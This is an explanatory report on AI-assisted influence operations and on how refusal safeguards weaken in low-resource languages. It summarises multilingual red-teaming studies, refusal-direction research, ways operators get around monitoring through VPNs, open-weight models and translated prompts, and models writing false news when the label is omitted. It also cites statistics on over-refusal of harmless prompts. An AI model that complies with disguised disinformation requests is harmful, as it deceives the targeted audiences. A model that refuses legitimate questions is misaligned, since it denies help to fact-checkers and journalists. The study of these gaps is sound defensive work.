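# Disinformation and influence operations in languages where AI safeguards are weakest

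## Influence operations, AI safeguards and the languages they cover

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. A government may run one against another country, a party may run one against its own voters, and either may pay a marketing firm to do the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) reports that networks linked to Russia and China have used artificial intelligence in such operations since at least 2022. The companies that make AI tools try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect misuse. Developers train and test these safeguards mostly in English, and many models refuse harmful requests less often in other languages. The safeguard gap is the difference between how well a safeguard works in English and in another language. How much the gap helps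 a propagandist depends on the language the propagandist types in, the language the audience reads, and the stages at which anyone checks for misuse.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads deliberately. Misinformation is false content regardless of intent, so a person who forwards a hoax in good faith spreads misinformation. An influence operation need not involve either. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines such operations by their covert or deceptive character, whether or not the message is true. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence stole thousands of genuine emails from the US Democratic National Committee and released them through an invented "hacktivist". A politician who lies under her own name spreads disinformation but is not running an influence operation.

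Some operators want to persuade people, some want to stir up those who already agree with them, and others want to bury an awkward story under noise. Noise does not have to be well written, so AI models can help produce it even in languages they still write clumsily.

### How far an operation spreads

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind, partly because they do not know what its operators wanted. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) instead proposed a six-category scale based on something outsiders can observe, which is how far the content spreads from where the operators planted it. A "breakout" happens when real users carry the content into a new community.

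1. The content stays on one platform, within the community where it started. A Polish network in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was back at zero within a couple of hours.
2. The content reaches new communities on one platform, or else the operators post on several platforms and break out on none. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and as of 2020 practically the only reactions came from its own accounts.
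3. The content breaks out on several platforms but has not reached the mainstream media. Operations seldom stay here long, because a story that spreads this well tends to attract journalists.
4. Mainstream media carry it. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from a fake website that an Iranian operation had built.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats it, as the musician Roger Waters did with the false claim that Syria's White Helmets rescue group was fake.
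6. It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence. The stolen Democratic emails belong here, because the committee's chair resigned over them.

An operation's rating can rise or fall over time. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran thousands of fake accounts, had little organic spread in 2014, reached the top of the scale in 2016 and was confined mostly to Instagram by late 2019.

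The scale helps analysts decide which operations need attention first, and an operation can rate highly even if it achieves little. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and perhaps 60 counter-protesters came, yet Nimmo puts the operation in Category Six because the invitation encouraged people to bring guns. The scale can also miss operations that never try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses fake personas that work by building relationships inside a community. The AI developer Anthropic reported this pattern in April 2025 among misuses of its own model.

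A further problem for small languages is that the categories depend on platforms, communities and media, and take no account of how many people read the language. A false story in every newspaper of a country of two million people gets the same rating, Category Four, as a false story in one American tabloid.

### What generative AI adds

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Their most obvious benefit to an influence operator is volume. Before these tools, operators often pasted the same sentences across hundreds of fake accounts, and investigators caught them by searching for the repeated text. A language model can write hundreds of comments that make the same point in different words. It can also translate, imitate the idiom of a place the operator has never visited, and give a fake persona a biography and a consistent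 way of talking. Image and voice generators can add a face and a voice.

Influence operators also use AI for office work, which gets less attention than it should. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described operators who used ChatGPT to write social media posts, design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise those channels' activity in Russian. The operation centred on the website of a supposed research institute, whose articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI sampled 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. It placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

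Much of this fits what Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023, after a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021. They expected cheap text generation to attract more propagandists, favour propaganda-for-hire firms, and make campaigns larger, more personal, more fluent and harder to detect. They also expected operators to succeed most with audiences whose languages were well represented in a model's training data.

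That last prediction complicates the worry about weak safeguards, because a model that has seen little text in a language may refuse less in that language but also write worse propaganda in it. Which effect is stronger can change as models improve. The forecast was based on the models of 2022, and developers had built several of these around a single national language, such as Chinese or Korean.

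### From the prompt to the reader

In a hypothetical case, a Russian speaker opens an account with a commercial chatbot and asks, in Russian, for forty Facebook comments in Mexican Spanish alleging that ballot papers have gone missing. Five safeguards could keep those comments from reaching a voter in Puebla.

Developers train models to decline certain kinds of request, and the share of harmful requests that a model declines is its refusal rate. This training has a weakness against propaganda because the wording of a request need not be violent or illegal. A request for forty comments from annoyed voters, for example, can pass for marketing or fiction.

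Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. It can block a prompt before the main model answers, or withhold the answer.

In account monitoring, the developer's staff and automated tools look at what an account does over days or weeks. A request that seems innocent alone can look suspicious when it is the thirtieth of its kind. Some of the evidence has nothing to do with wording. The operators in OpenAI's August 2026 case used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. The company banned their accounts.

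Once the comments are on Facebook, the AI developer has no control over them. The platform's moderators and automated filters can remove posts for their content, or accounts for behaving like a network, for instance by posting at the same time. But they don't have the prompt, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that a platform will struggle to tell whether a campaign used a language model at all unless it works with the model's developer.

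Fact-checkers act last, investigating a claim after people have begun to share it. They can do this only if some organisation employs people who read the language.

An operator faces fewer of these obstacles with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The operator runs it on their own machine, so no developer monitors its use, and no safety classifier applies unless the operator installs one. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but the operator can weaken that tendency with further training. The platform and the fact-checkers may then be the only obstacles left.

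### Operator's language, prompt language, output language

In the invented case, the operator's own language and the prompt language, in which the operator writes instructions to the model, are both Russian. The output language, in which the model writes for the audience, is Spanish. The safeguards do not all work on the same one of these three.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | Language it has to handle in this case |
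|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | AI developer | Mainly Russian, the language of the request |
| Safety classifier | AI developer | Russian if it checks prompts, Spanish if it checks answers |
| Account monitoring | AI developer | Both, plus signals such as location and timing |
| Platform moderation | Social media company | Spanish, plus the behaviour of the accounts |
| Fact-checking | News and civil society organisations | Spanish |

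So a model that was bad at refusing harmful requests in Spanish would give this operator little extra help, because the request is in Russian, but poor moderation of Spanish posts on Facebook would help a great deal.

The operator also does not need to write the request in the audience's language. They could write it in English, or use a translation tool to put it into whichever language the model refuses least, and still ask for the Spanish comments they need to reach Mexican voters. A refusal rate in the audience's language is therefore weak evidence of that audience's exposure, whereas the quality of moderation in that language affects it directly.

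The operator's own language also matters because it can leave traces in the text. Investigators have long identified foreign operators by misused idioms or odd punctuation. On the website in its August 2026 case, OpenAI found Germany's "traffic-light coalition" rendered as "the Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for a traffic light. That text did not come from OpenAI's models and looked like machine translation. When the same operators used ChatGPT, they told it to remove signs that they were Russian.

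### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets for training or testing AI, however many speakers it has. Researchers use the label loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found that researchers had applied it to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. They scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on available resources, including text collections, models, tests and dictionaries. Nearly 74% scored below 10, and only 2.4% scored above 50.

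Hausa, a West African language, has 80 to 100 million speakers. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) counts about 7 million words of catalogued Hausa text. For Fongbe, which about 2 million people speak in Benin, it counts roughly 170,000 words, about the length of two novels. Most of the Fongbe text is religious material from a website whose terms forbid its use in machine learning.

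The Hausa total is a minimum, since it leaves out the large collections of automatically gathered web pages. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 108 megabytes of text in the Hausa Wikipedia, which alone should come to more than 7 million words. It also lists 10.7 gigabytes for English, about a hundred times as much, and 1.1 megabytes for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well it is covered. Tan and Duan (2026) report in *Beyond Catalogue Counts* that 118 of the 200 most widely spoken languages have no dataset in either of two major research catalogues. Some of these gaps are due to poor record-keeping. When Tan and Duan searched the research literature for the 141 languages with the thinnest catalogue coverage, they found 609 datasets in 53 of them but confirmed none in the other 88.

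The imbalance reaches AI models mainly through the web, the source of much of their training text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, processed almost 100 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that about 40% of the documents were in English. The text collected for smaller languages is also less clean. Software has to guess each page's language, and the best results for Swahili came from discarding almost 65% of the pages it had labelled as Swahili.

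Persian shows that a language can be short of datasets without being short of text. It accounted for 0.70% of pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot, against 40.6% for English, but that was slightly more than Arabic, and one Persian collection holds 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) argue in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that Persian lacks annotation, meaning text that people have labelled for a particular purpose. Some tasks are well supplied, but specialist subjects and preference data are not. Preference data records which of two answers people judged better, and developers use it to teach models how to respond, including when to decline. A model may therefore have been trained on enough Persian to write it fluently, but on much less Persian data that teaches it when to refuse.

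## Why safeguards weaken outside English, and by how much

A language model learns to write and to refuse harmful requests in separate stages, and the second stage covers far fewer languages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. If that text includes some Swahili, the model learns some Swahili, even if the developer didn't plan for it. Safety training comes later and uses harmful requests paired with suitable responses, or preference data. Someone has to write or check that material in each language, and most of it is in English.

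Developers depend on refusal carrying over from English to other languages. It does to some extent, because a model uses some of the same internal machinery to handle the same idea in different languages. It carries over less well to languages where the model saw little text during pretraining. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that GPT-4 answered many harmful requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English, and researchers have since found similar gaps in many other models.

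Safety research is biased toward English, as training is. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and excluded 28% as off topic. Among the safety papers from 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered at least one other language. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as much research as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

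The survey also covered 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published a report on them. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers may do this work without reporting it.

A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Yong and colleagues point out that training a model to be less toxic or less biased in one language can work well in others, while refusal training does not. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes. A model may fail to detect that a request is harmful because it had little pretraining in the language, or it may detect the harm but not tend to refuse because it had little safety training in that language. To compare these causes properly, outsiders would need to know how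 much of each language was used in each stage, which developers seldom publish. However, researchers can examine what happens inside an open-weight model.

### Refusal directions

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers called activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the points in each group, and draw an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. This arrow is the refusal direction. Some researchers call it a harmfulness direction, since they compute it from the prompts and not from the answers. In symbols,

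$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average and the division makes the arrow one unit long. A new prompt with activations $h$ then gets a score, $s = h \cdot v$, for how far it lies along the arrow.

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this pattern helps cause refusal. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction, so describing it as a single direction is a simplification.

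To compare languages, researchers compute a refusal direction for each and measure the angles between them. They also test whether one language's direction changes refusals in another, or still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones there. Wang and colleagues did this for 14 languages in 2025 and concluded that the refusal direction is universal across languages in which a model has learned to refuse. A direction computed from English worked almost perfectly in the other languages. They attributed the remaining weakness in those languages to harmful and harmless prompts lying too close together, rather than to an error in the direction.

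### Detecting harm without refusing

In June 2026, Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested that explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl. Ten had more than 1%, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six had less than 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In each language they gave three small open-weight models 572 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

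On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell the least between the high- and low-resource groups, from 94.5% to 70.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 83.5% to 32.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 85.6% to 28.8%.

The researchers then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. Scores for harmful and harmless Khmer prompts were not mixed at random, as they would be if the model had no information about harm in Khmer. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in some cases where the model seldom refused.

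Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored above harmless ones, but below harmful prompts in languages like English, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model normally refuses. When the researchers artificially raised the scores, many of the refusals returned, though the lower-resource languages needed a larger increase.

This is good evidence that the models register some difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, but weaker evidence that they detect harm itself. The harmful prompts come from collections of blatant requests and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions, so the scores may partly track subject matter. Aziz and colleagues did test classifiers built on these scores on two other safety datasets. The best one for Gemma was right more than 90% of the time on both. The best results for Llama were about 77% and 71%, where guessing would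 give 50%.

The researchers propose a repair that adjusts the model's activations without retraining it. A small classifier reads a prompt's position along ten directions instead of one, and the researchers reset its cut-off point using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The system pushes the activations towards refusal if the classifier flags the prompt as harmful, and away from refusal if it doesn't, so that harmless requests get an answer. Across the three models and six low-resource languages, this raised refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, and of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%.

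Even after the repair, refusal rates stayed low in some languages. Qwen had refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, slightly below its rate for harmless ones, and the repair raised this to 32.2%. In about two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt, but the push towards refusal did not work. With Llama, the repair made results worse until the researchers added examples from the target language.

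It also requires access to the model's internals. Developers could use it in their own products, but a propagandist running an open-weight model has no reason to install it.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) noted that the claim of universality was based on 14 languages, of which only Yoruba was clearly low-resource. In October 2026 Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the procedure on one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

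The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English direction lowered this failure rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including the one they came from.

The failure in Tajik is surprising because Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, and Persian was in the middle group in the June experiment. Tajik's Cyrillic alphabet may matter, but Ivanova did not isolate the effect of the script.

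The two results are largely compatible, since a faint signal could produce both. Ivanova found that harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated overall in Bashkir and Tajik, while Aziz and colleagues tested only whether harmful prompts tend to lie further along a single line. The Bashkir signal also most resembled the English one in layers after the one where researchers usually measure it, so part of the signal may be present but in a different place. Neither experiment covered a model with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the largest commercial models may work differently.

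Ivanova's figures may also overstate compliance, because they include every answer that is not a refusal. A model that barely knows Tajik may produce an answer that neither refuses nor complies.

### Low refusal and low understanding

A model that does not understand a harmful request can repeat it back, change the subject or produce gibberish. These responses are not refusals, but they are useless to a propagandist. This is the main problem in measuring the safeguard gap, because models often refuse least in the languages they understand least.

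The effect can be large, as in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. It used a third label for answers that were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language, rather than counting only refusals.

| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear |
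|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Llama's refusals fell from 100 to 7, but only 12 of its Somali answers gave the user anything resembling what the request asked for. Aya-23-8B complied with 17 requests in English and only four in Somali, so a user who switched to Somali would have got less harmful material from it. Dahir also read the 30 Somali answers that counted as compliance, across all four models, and found nine coherent passages in Somali, all from Gemma.

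Dahir gave the models 50 harmless requests to check whether they could write useful Somali. Gemma gave helpful answers 32% of the time, Aya and Llama 2% each, and Qwen never did. A model that can't answer an ordinary question in Somali is unlikely to write convincing propaganda in it.

Gemma is the more worrying case because it wrote all the coherent harmful answers. It was also the most proficient in Somali and refused the largest number of harmful requests, which suggests that refusal improves with proficiency in a language. A model could therefore become more useful to a propagandist as its proficiency grows, even while its refusal rate rises.

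How a model splits up words may contribute to weaker safeguards. The four models split Somali into 2.2 to 2.5 pieces per word, compared with about 1.1 for English. Gemma split Somali the least and refused the most requests, but Aya split it the second least and refused the fewest, so word splitting cannot be the main cause.

The exact size of the Somali gap is uncertain for other reasons too. Dahir was the only translator and checker. The English prompts come from well-known public tests that may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the measured English refusal rate.

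### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Native speakers can judge directly whether a model has understood a prompt. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts for a Nigerian setting and tested them on six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language assessed a 30% sample of the answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. The table gives their results for English and Yoruba as percentages of all prompts in the sample.

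| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 25 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 13 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 34 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |

Qwen3 32B gave the fewest harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts, so its low rate is not evidence of safety. GPT-4o Mini shows the clearest safeguard failure. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts but refused almost none of them, and its rate of harmful answers more than doubled. Aya 101's training included Yoruba, yet the model understood little of it and gave the most harmful answers in English, so wide language coverage alone did not help.

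Nigerian Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, and most of the models understood it far better than Yoruba, which also made them better able to produce harmful answers. Llama 3.3 70B refused about as many prompts in Pidgin (36%) as in English (38%), but its harmful answers rose from 16% in English to 31% in Pidgin. A test that measured only refusals would have missed this increase.

The comprehension scores are only a rough measure. GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% in English, probably because a short refusal gives an annotator little evidence of understanding. The sample also works out to about 120 answers per model and language, so differences of a few points mean little.

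Gemini 2.0 Flash understood at least 92% of the prompts in each of English, Yoruba and Pidgin, and gave harmful answers no more often in Yoruba or Pidgin than in English. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looks much worse in another test. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, gave it harmful prompts in January 2026 and reported refusal rates of about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with some 2 million speakers.

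Much of the difference between these results may come from the method. Faruna used 14 prompts per language, so a single answer moves the rate by seven percentage points, which is more than the reported difference between Yoruba and Igbo. The software that counted refusals looked for English phrases, so it could miss a refusal written in Igala. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others used a different framing that Faruna reports makes the model comply more often in English too.

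Faruna wrote the prompts in each language instead of translating them, partly to rule out poor comprehension, but a model can still misunderstand a well-written prompt. Four harmful answers, one in each West African language, are better evidence because the model had refused the same requests in English. The gap is therefore real for some requests, but the 35% figure for Igala is too uncertain to apply to the language as a whole.

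### Smaller gaps in the ten-language joint test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much narrower gap. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led government institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom in testing two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi (Persian), French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations of prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to manipulate the model.

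The testers counted acceptable answers, meaning those that were safe and relevant, rather than refusals. Requiring relevance kept nonsense from counting as a success. They also added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category. One model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and the other 73.7% (the report does not identify which is which), and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. Meaningless output was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in the other languages.

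A smaller gap is to be expected here than in Somali, because most of the languages have far more text online, the models are larger, and the prompts included harmless ones that a model can easily answer acceptably. Some results were also weaker than the averages suggest. When prompts tried to manipulate the model, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about 50% of the time in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points. On privacy, English scored lower than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

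The test's results also depended on who marked the answers. Human annotators disagreed with an AI judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, which the AI judge accepted.

Most of the studies described here use an AI judge or other software to mark at least some answers, and these tools make errors in both directions. When Aziz and colleagues compared their judge's marks with people's, the judge had counted too many answers as refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators on ten African languages and found that models refused unsafe prompts more often in English translation than in the original languages. But the evaluator that could read longer texts counted more refusals in the African languages than the other one did, so some of a measured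 gap can come from the tool.

### Inconsistency and excessive refusal

Safeguards can fail in other languages in ways besides low refusal. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls, and the rest dealt with subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. An AI judge labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The ambiguous category, which includes nonsense, made up 54% of one older Qwen model's answers in Odia.

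In the study, the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Even fairly consistent labelling could produce a figure this low. If each translation had an independent 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. The labels also overlap. The guidelines for human annotators allow an appropriate refusal to count as safe, so two sensible answers can be recorded as a disagreement.

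The share of answers the judge called unsafe ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen 1.5. It was 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.3% for Llama 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and 45.5% for Mistral 7B. For an operator who can pick any of these models, the choice of model probably matters more than the choice between Hindi and Odia.

Some models refuse too many harmless prompts in languages other than English. In IndicSafe, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. It found that one model refused fewer unsafe prompts outside English, while the other refused them about as often as in English but increased its refusals of safe prompts from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. In every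 language, at least 94.6% of the answers were in the language of the prompt, which makes it less likely that the models were simply confused. Excessive refusal does little to help propagandists, but it can keep fact-checkers and journalists from getting help with legitimate questions about politics.

### Political requests

Most of these tests mix propaganda with requests about weapons, crime or self-harm, which a model may treat differently. In Dahir's Somali test, misinformation had the smallest gap between English and Somali refusal rates of the seven categories. The English rate was 53 percentage points higher on average, compared with 80 points higher for privacy. The test had only 15 misinformation prompts, so this is a rough indication.

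In the Nigerian test, the six models together refused only 40% of openly manipulative political prompts in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. They refused requests for harmful instructions more often, at 52% in both English and Pidgin. The ten-language joint test had no disinformation category, so its reassuring averages are weak evidence of how models handle propaganda. Tests built around false news, such as GlobalLies, measure this more directly.

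### Newer models

By December 2026, most of the models in these studies were well behind those the leading companies offered. The three in the June 2026 experiment, for example, date from 2024. Results on newer models are scarce and mostly cover languages with plenty of text.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* tested GPT-5.4-mini on 190 kinds of harmful request in nine arrangements of English, Spanish and Chinese. The model refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in each arrangement, so the arrangements differed by at most about two percentage points. This is an improvement on older models, but Spanish and Chinese are among the easiest languages to achieve it in, so the result does not show how the model would respond in Hausa or Tajik.

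Excessive refusal has become rare in at least one field, medicine. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, with the highest rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Newer models do not always refuse harmful requests more reliably than older ones, even apart from differences between languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat product made such answers less frequent. The card also notes that the quality of the model's output varies by language.

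The older results still matter because people can keep using open-weight models after better ones are released. A downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 will still be as bad at refusing harmful requests in Yoruba as it was in 2024. Safeguards also vary between open models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the average share of harmful requests that succeeded in low-resource languages ranged from about 1% to 37%, depending on the model.

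## What models do when asked to write false news in different languages

A request for false news can pass for ordinary writing work, like the earlier request for forty Facebook comments, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions is suspicious because of its subject. An article about two cases of Marburg virus in Ghana would have been accurate in July 2022, when the country confirmed two cases, but in most countries at most times the same article would be a dangerous hoax. A reporter and a propagandist could ask for it in identical words, so a model can't refuse only the propagandist unless it can distinguish true claims from false ones.

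Models are unreliable judges of whether a claim is true. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested them as fact-checkers in several languages and found that they misjudged factual-sounding claims more often than opinions and were especially weak in underrepresented languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. A model also has nothing to check a claim against if the claim is newer than its training text.

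Models also write false news when the request makes the falsehood plain. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) gave models real news articles and asked for versions with invented details that contradicted them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 wrote the article about half the time (47% to 51%). When the prompt also called the task fake news, the rate fell to between 10% and 13%. The task had hardly changed, so the models were responding largely to the label, which a propagandist has no reason to include.

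Training data may be part of the reason. Kaneko and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the 417,787 examples in seven public safety datasets. Only 0.33% concerned fake news, compared with 4.2% for toxic content and 3.9% for social bias.

The same researchers asked models to tell their own fake articles from the real originals. The models scored between 56 and 68, where guessing would score 50. A simple classifier using the activations of the six open-weight models scored 66 to 83, which suggests that those models contain information about falsehood that they do not use. But models wrote all the fake articles and news outlets wrote all the real ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text.

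### Prompt language and target country in GlobalLies

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, April 2026) measured separately how models' compliance depends on the language of the request and on the country the lie is about. For the GlobalLies dataset, native speakers collected 50 to 60 false claims from each of eight places: the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. The claims circulated in 2025, and local fact-checkers had debunked all of them. The researchers turned the claims into 440 requests for news articles and translated each request by hand into Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu.

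The researchers first gave these requests to GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. Native speakers marked each model's 3,520 answers as complying or refusing. Annotators agreed on 97% of a trial sample of 100. Both models date from 2024, so their training data probably did not include the fact-checks.

The prompt language alone made a large difference to how often the models complied. Llama wrote 69% of the requested articles about Nigeria when asked in English, 88% in Urdu and all of them in Nepali. GPT-4o wrote 77% of those about Cameroon when asked in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. When asked in Nepali, Llama complied more than 97% of the time, whichever place the claim came from. Each of these percentages is based on only 50 to 60 requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

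Compliance also varied with the country the article was about. In English, Llama wrote 68% of the requested articles about the United States and at least 96% of those about many non-Western places, although Nigeria, at 69%, was an exception. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the country, because a hoax about the United States and one about Nepal also differ in other ways.

To isolate the effect of the country, Khan and colleagues turned the requests into templates and filled in names from a list of 6,867 entities in 195 countries, including cities, politicians, news agencies and religious groups. The same hoax could then be about Chicago or about Mbabane, the capital of Eswatini. Llama answered 669,280 of these requests. In English, it complied with 65.6% of requests about the United States, 65.9% about the United Kingdom and 65.2% about Australia, compared with 82.0% about Yemen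 and 83.3% about Eswatini. Two other open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, also complied least often with requests about North America.

Differences in how much training data models have about each place could explain much of this. One template alleges that a city has banned women from driving, and a model trained on millions of pages about American cities can more easily identify that as false of Chicago than of Mbabane. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from safety training that concentrated on American examples. Filling in the template's blanks can also produce a true claim by accident, but the researchers checked 50 requests and found only two that someone could read as true.

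A second copy of Llama judged the answers in this larger run because there were too many for people to read. On the original claims, its judgments had matched the human annotators' 89.9% of the time, though less often in Igbo. The gap between languages looks different in this run. Llama's compliance in Nepali ranged from 73% to 87% depending on the country, well below the human-annotated figure, and compliance in French and Farsi was often lower than in English. The judge's errors and the altered requests may each explain some of the change.

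The larger run also shows that the language gap depends on whom the lie is about. The table gives Llama's average compliance (%) across all countries and the correlation described in the next subsection.

| Prompt language | Lies about public figures | Lies about countries | Lies about religious groups | Correlation with human development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 | 77 | 88 | −0.35 |
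| French | 37 | 70 | 67 | −0.42 |
| Arabic | 69 | 80 | 75 | −0.20 |
| Turkish | 83 | 90 | 84 | −0.28 |
| Igbo | 62 | 76 | 78 | −0.15 |
| Nepali | 76 | 81 | 85 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Urdu | 68 | 74 | 64 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Farsi | 58 | 62 | 60 | 0.01 (not significant) |

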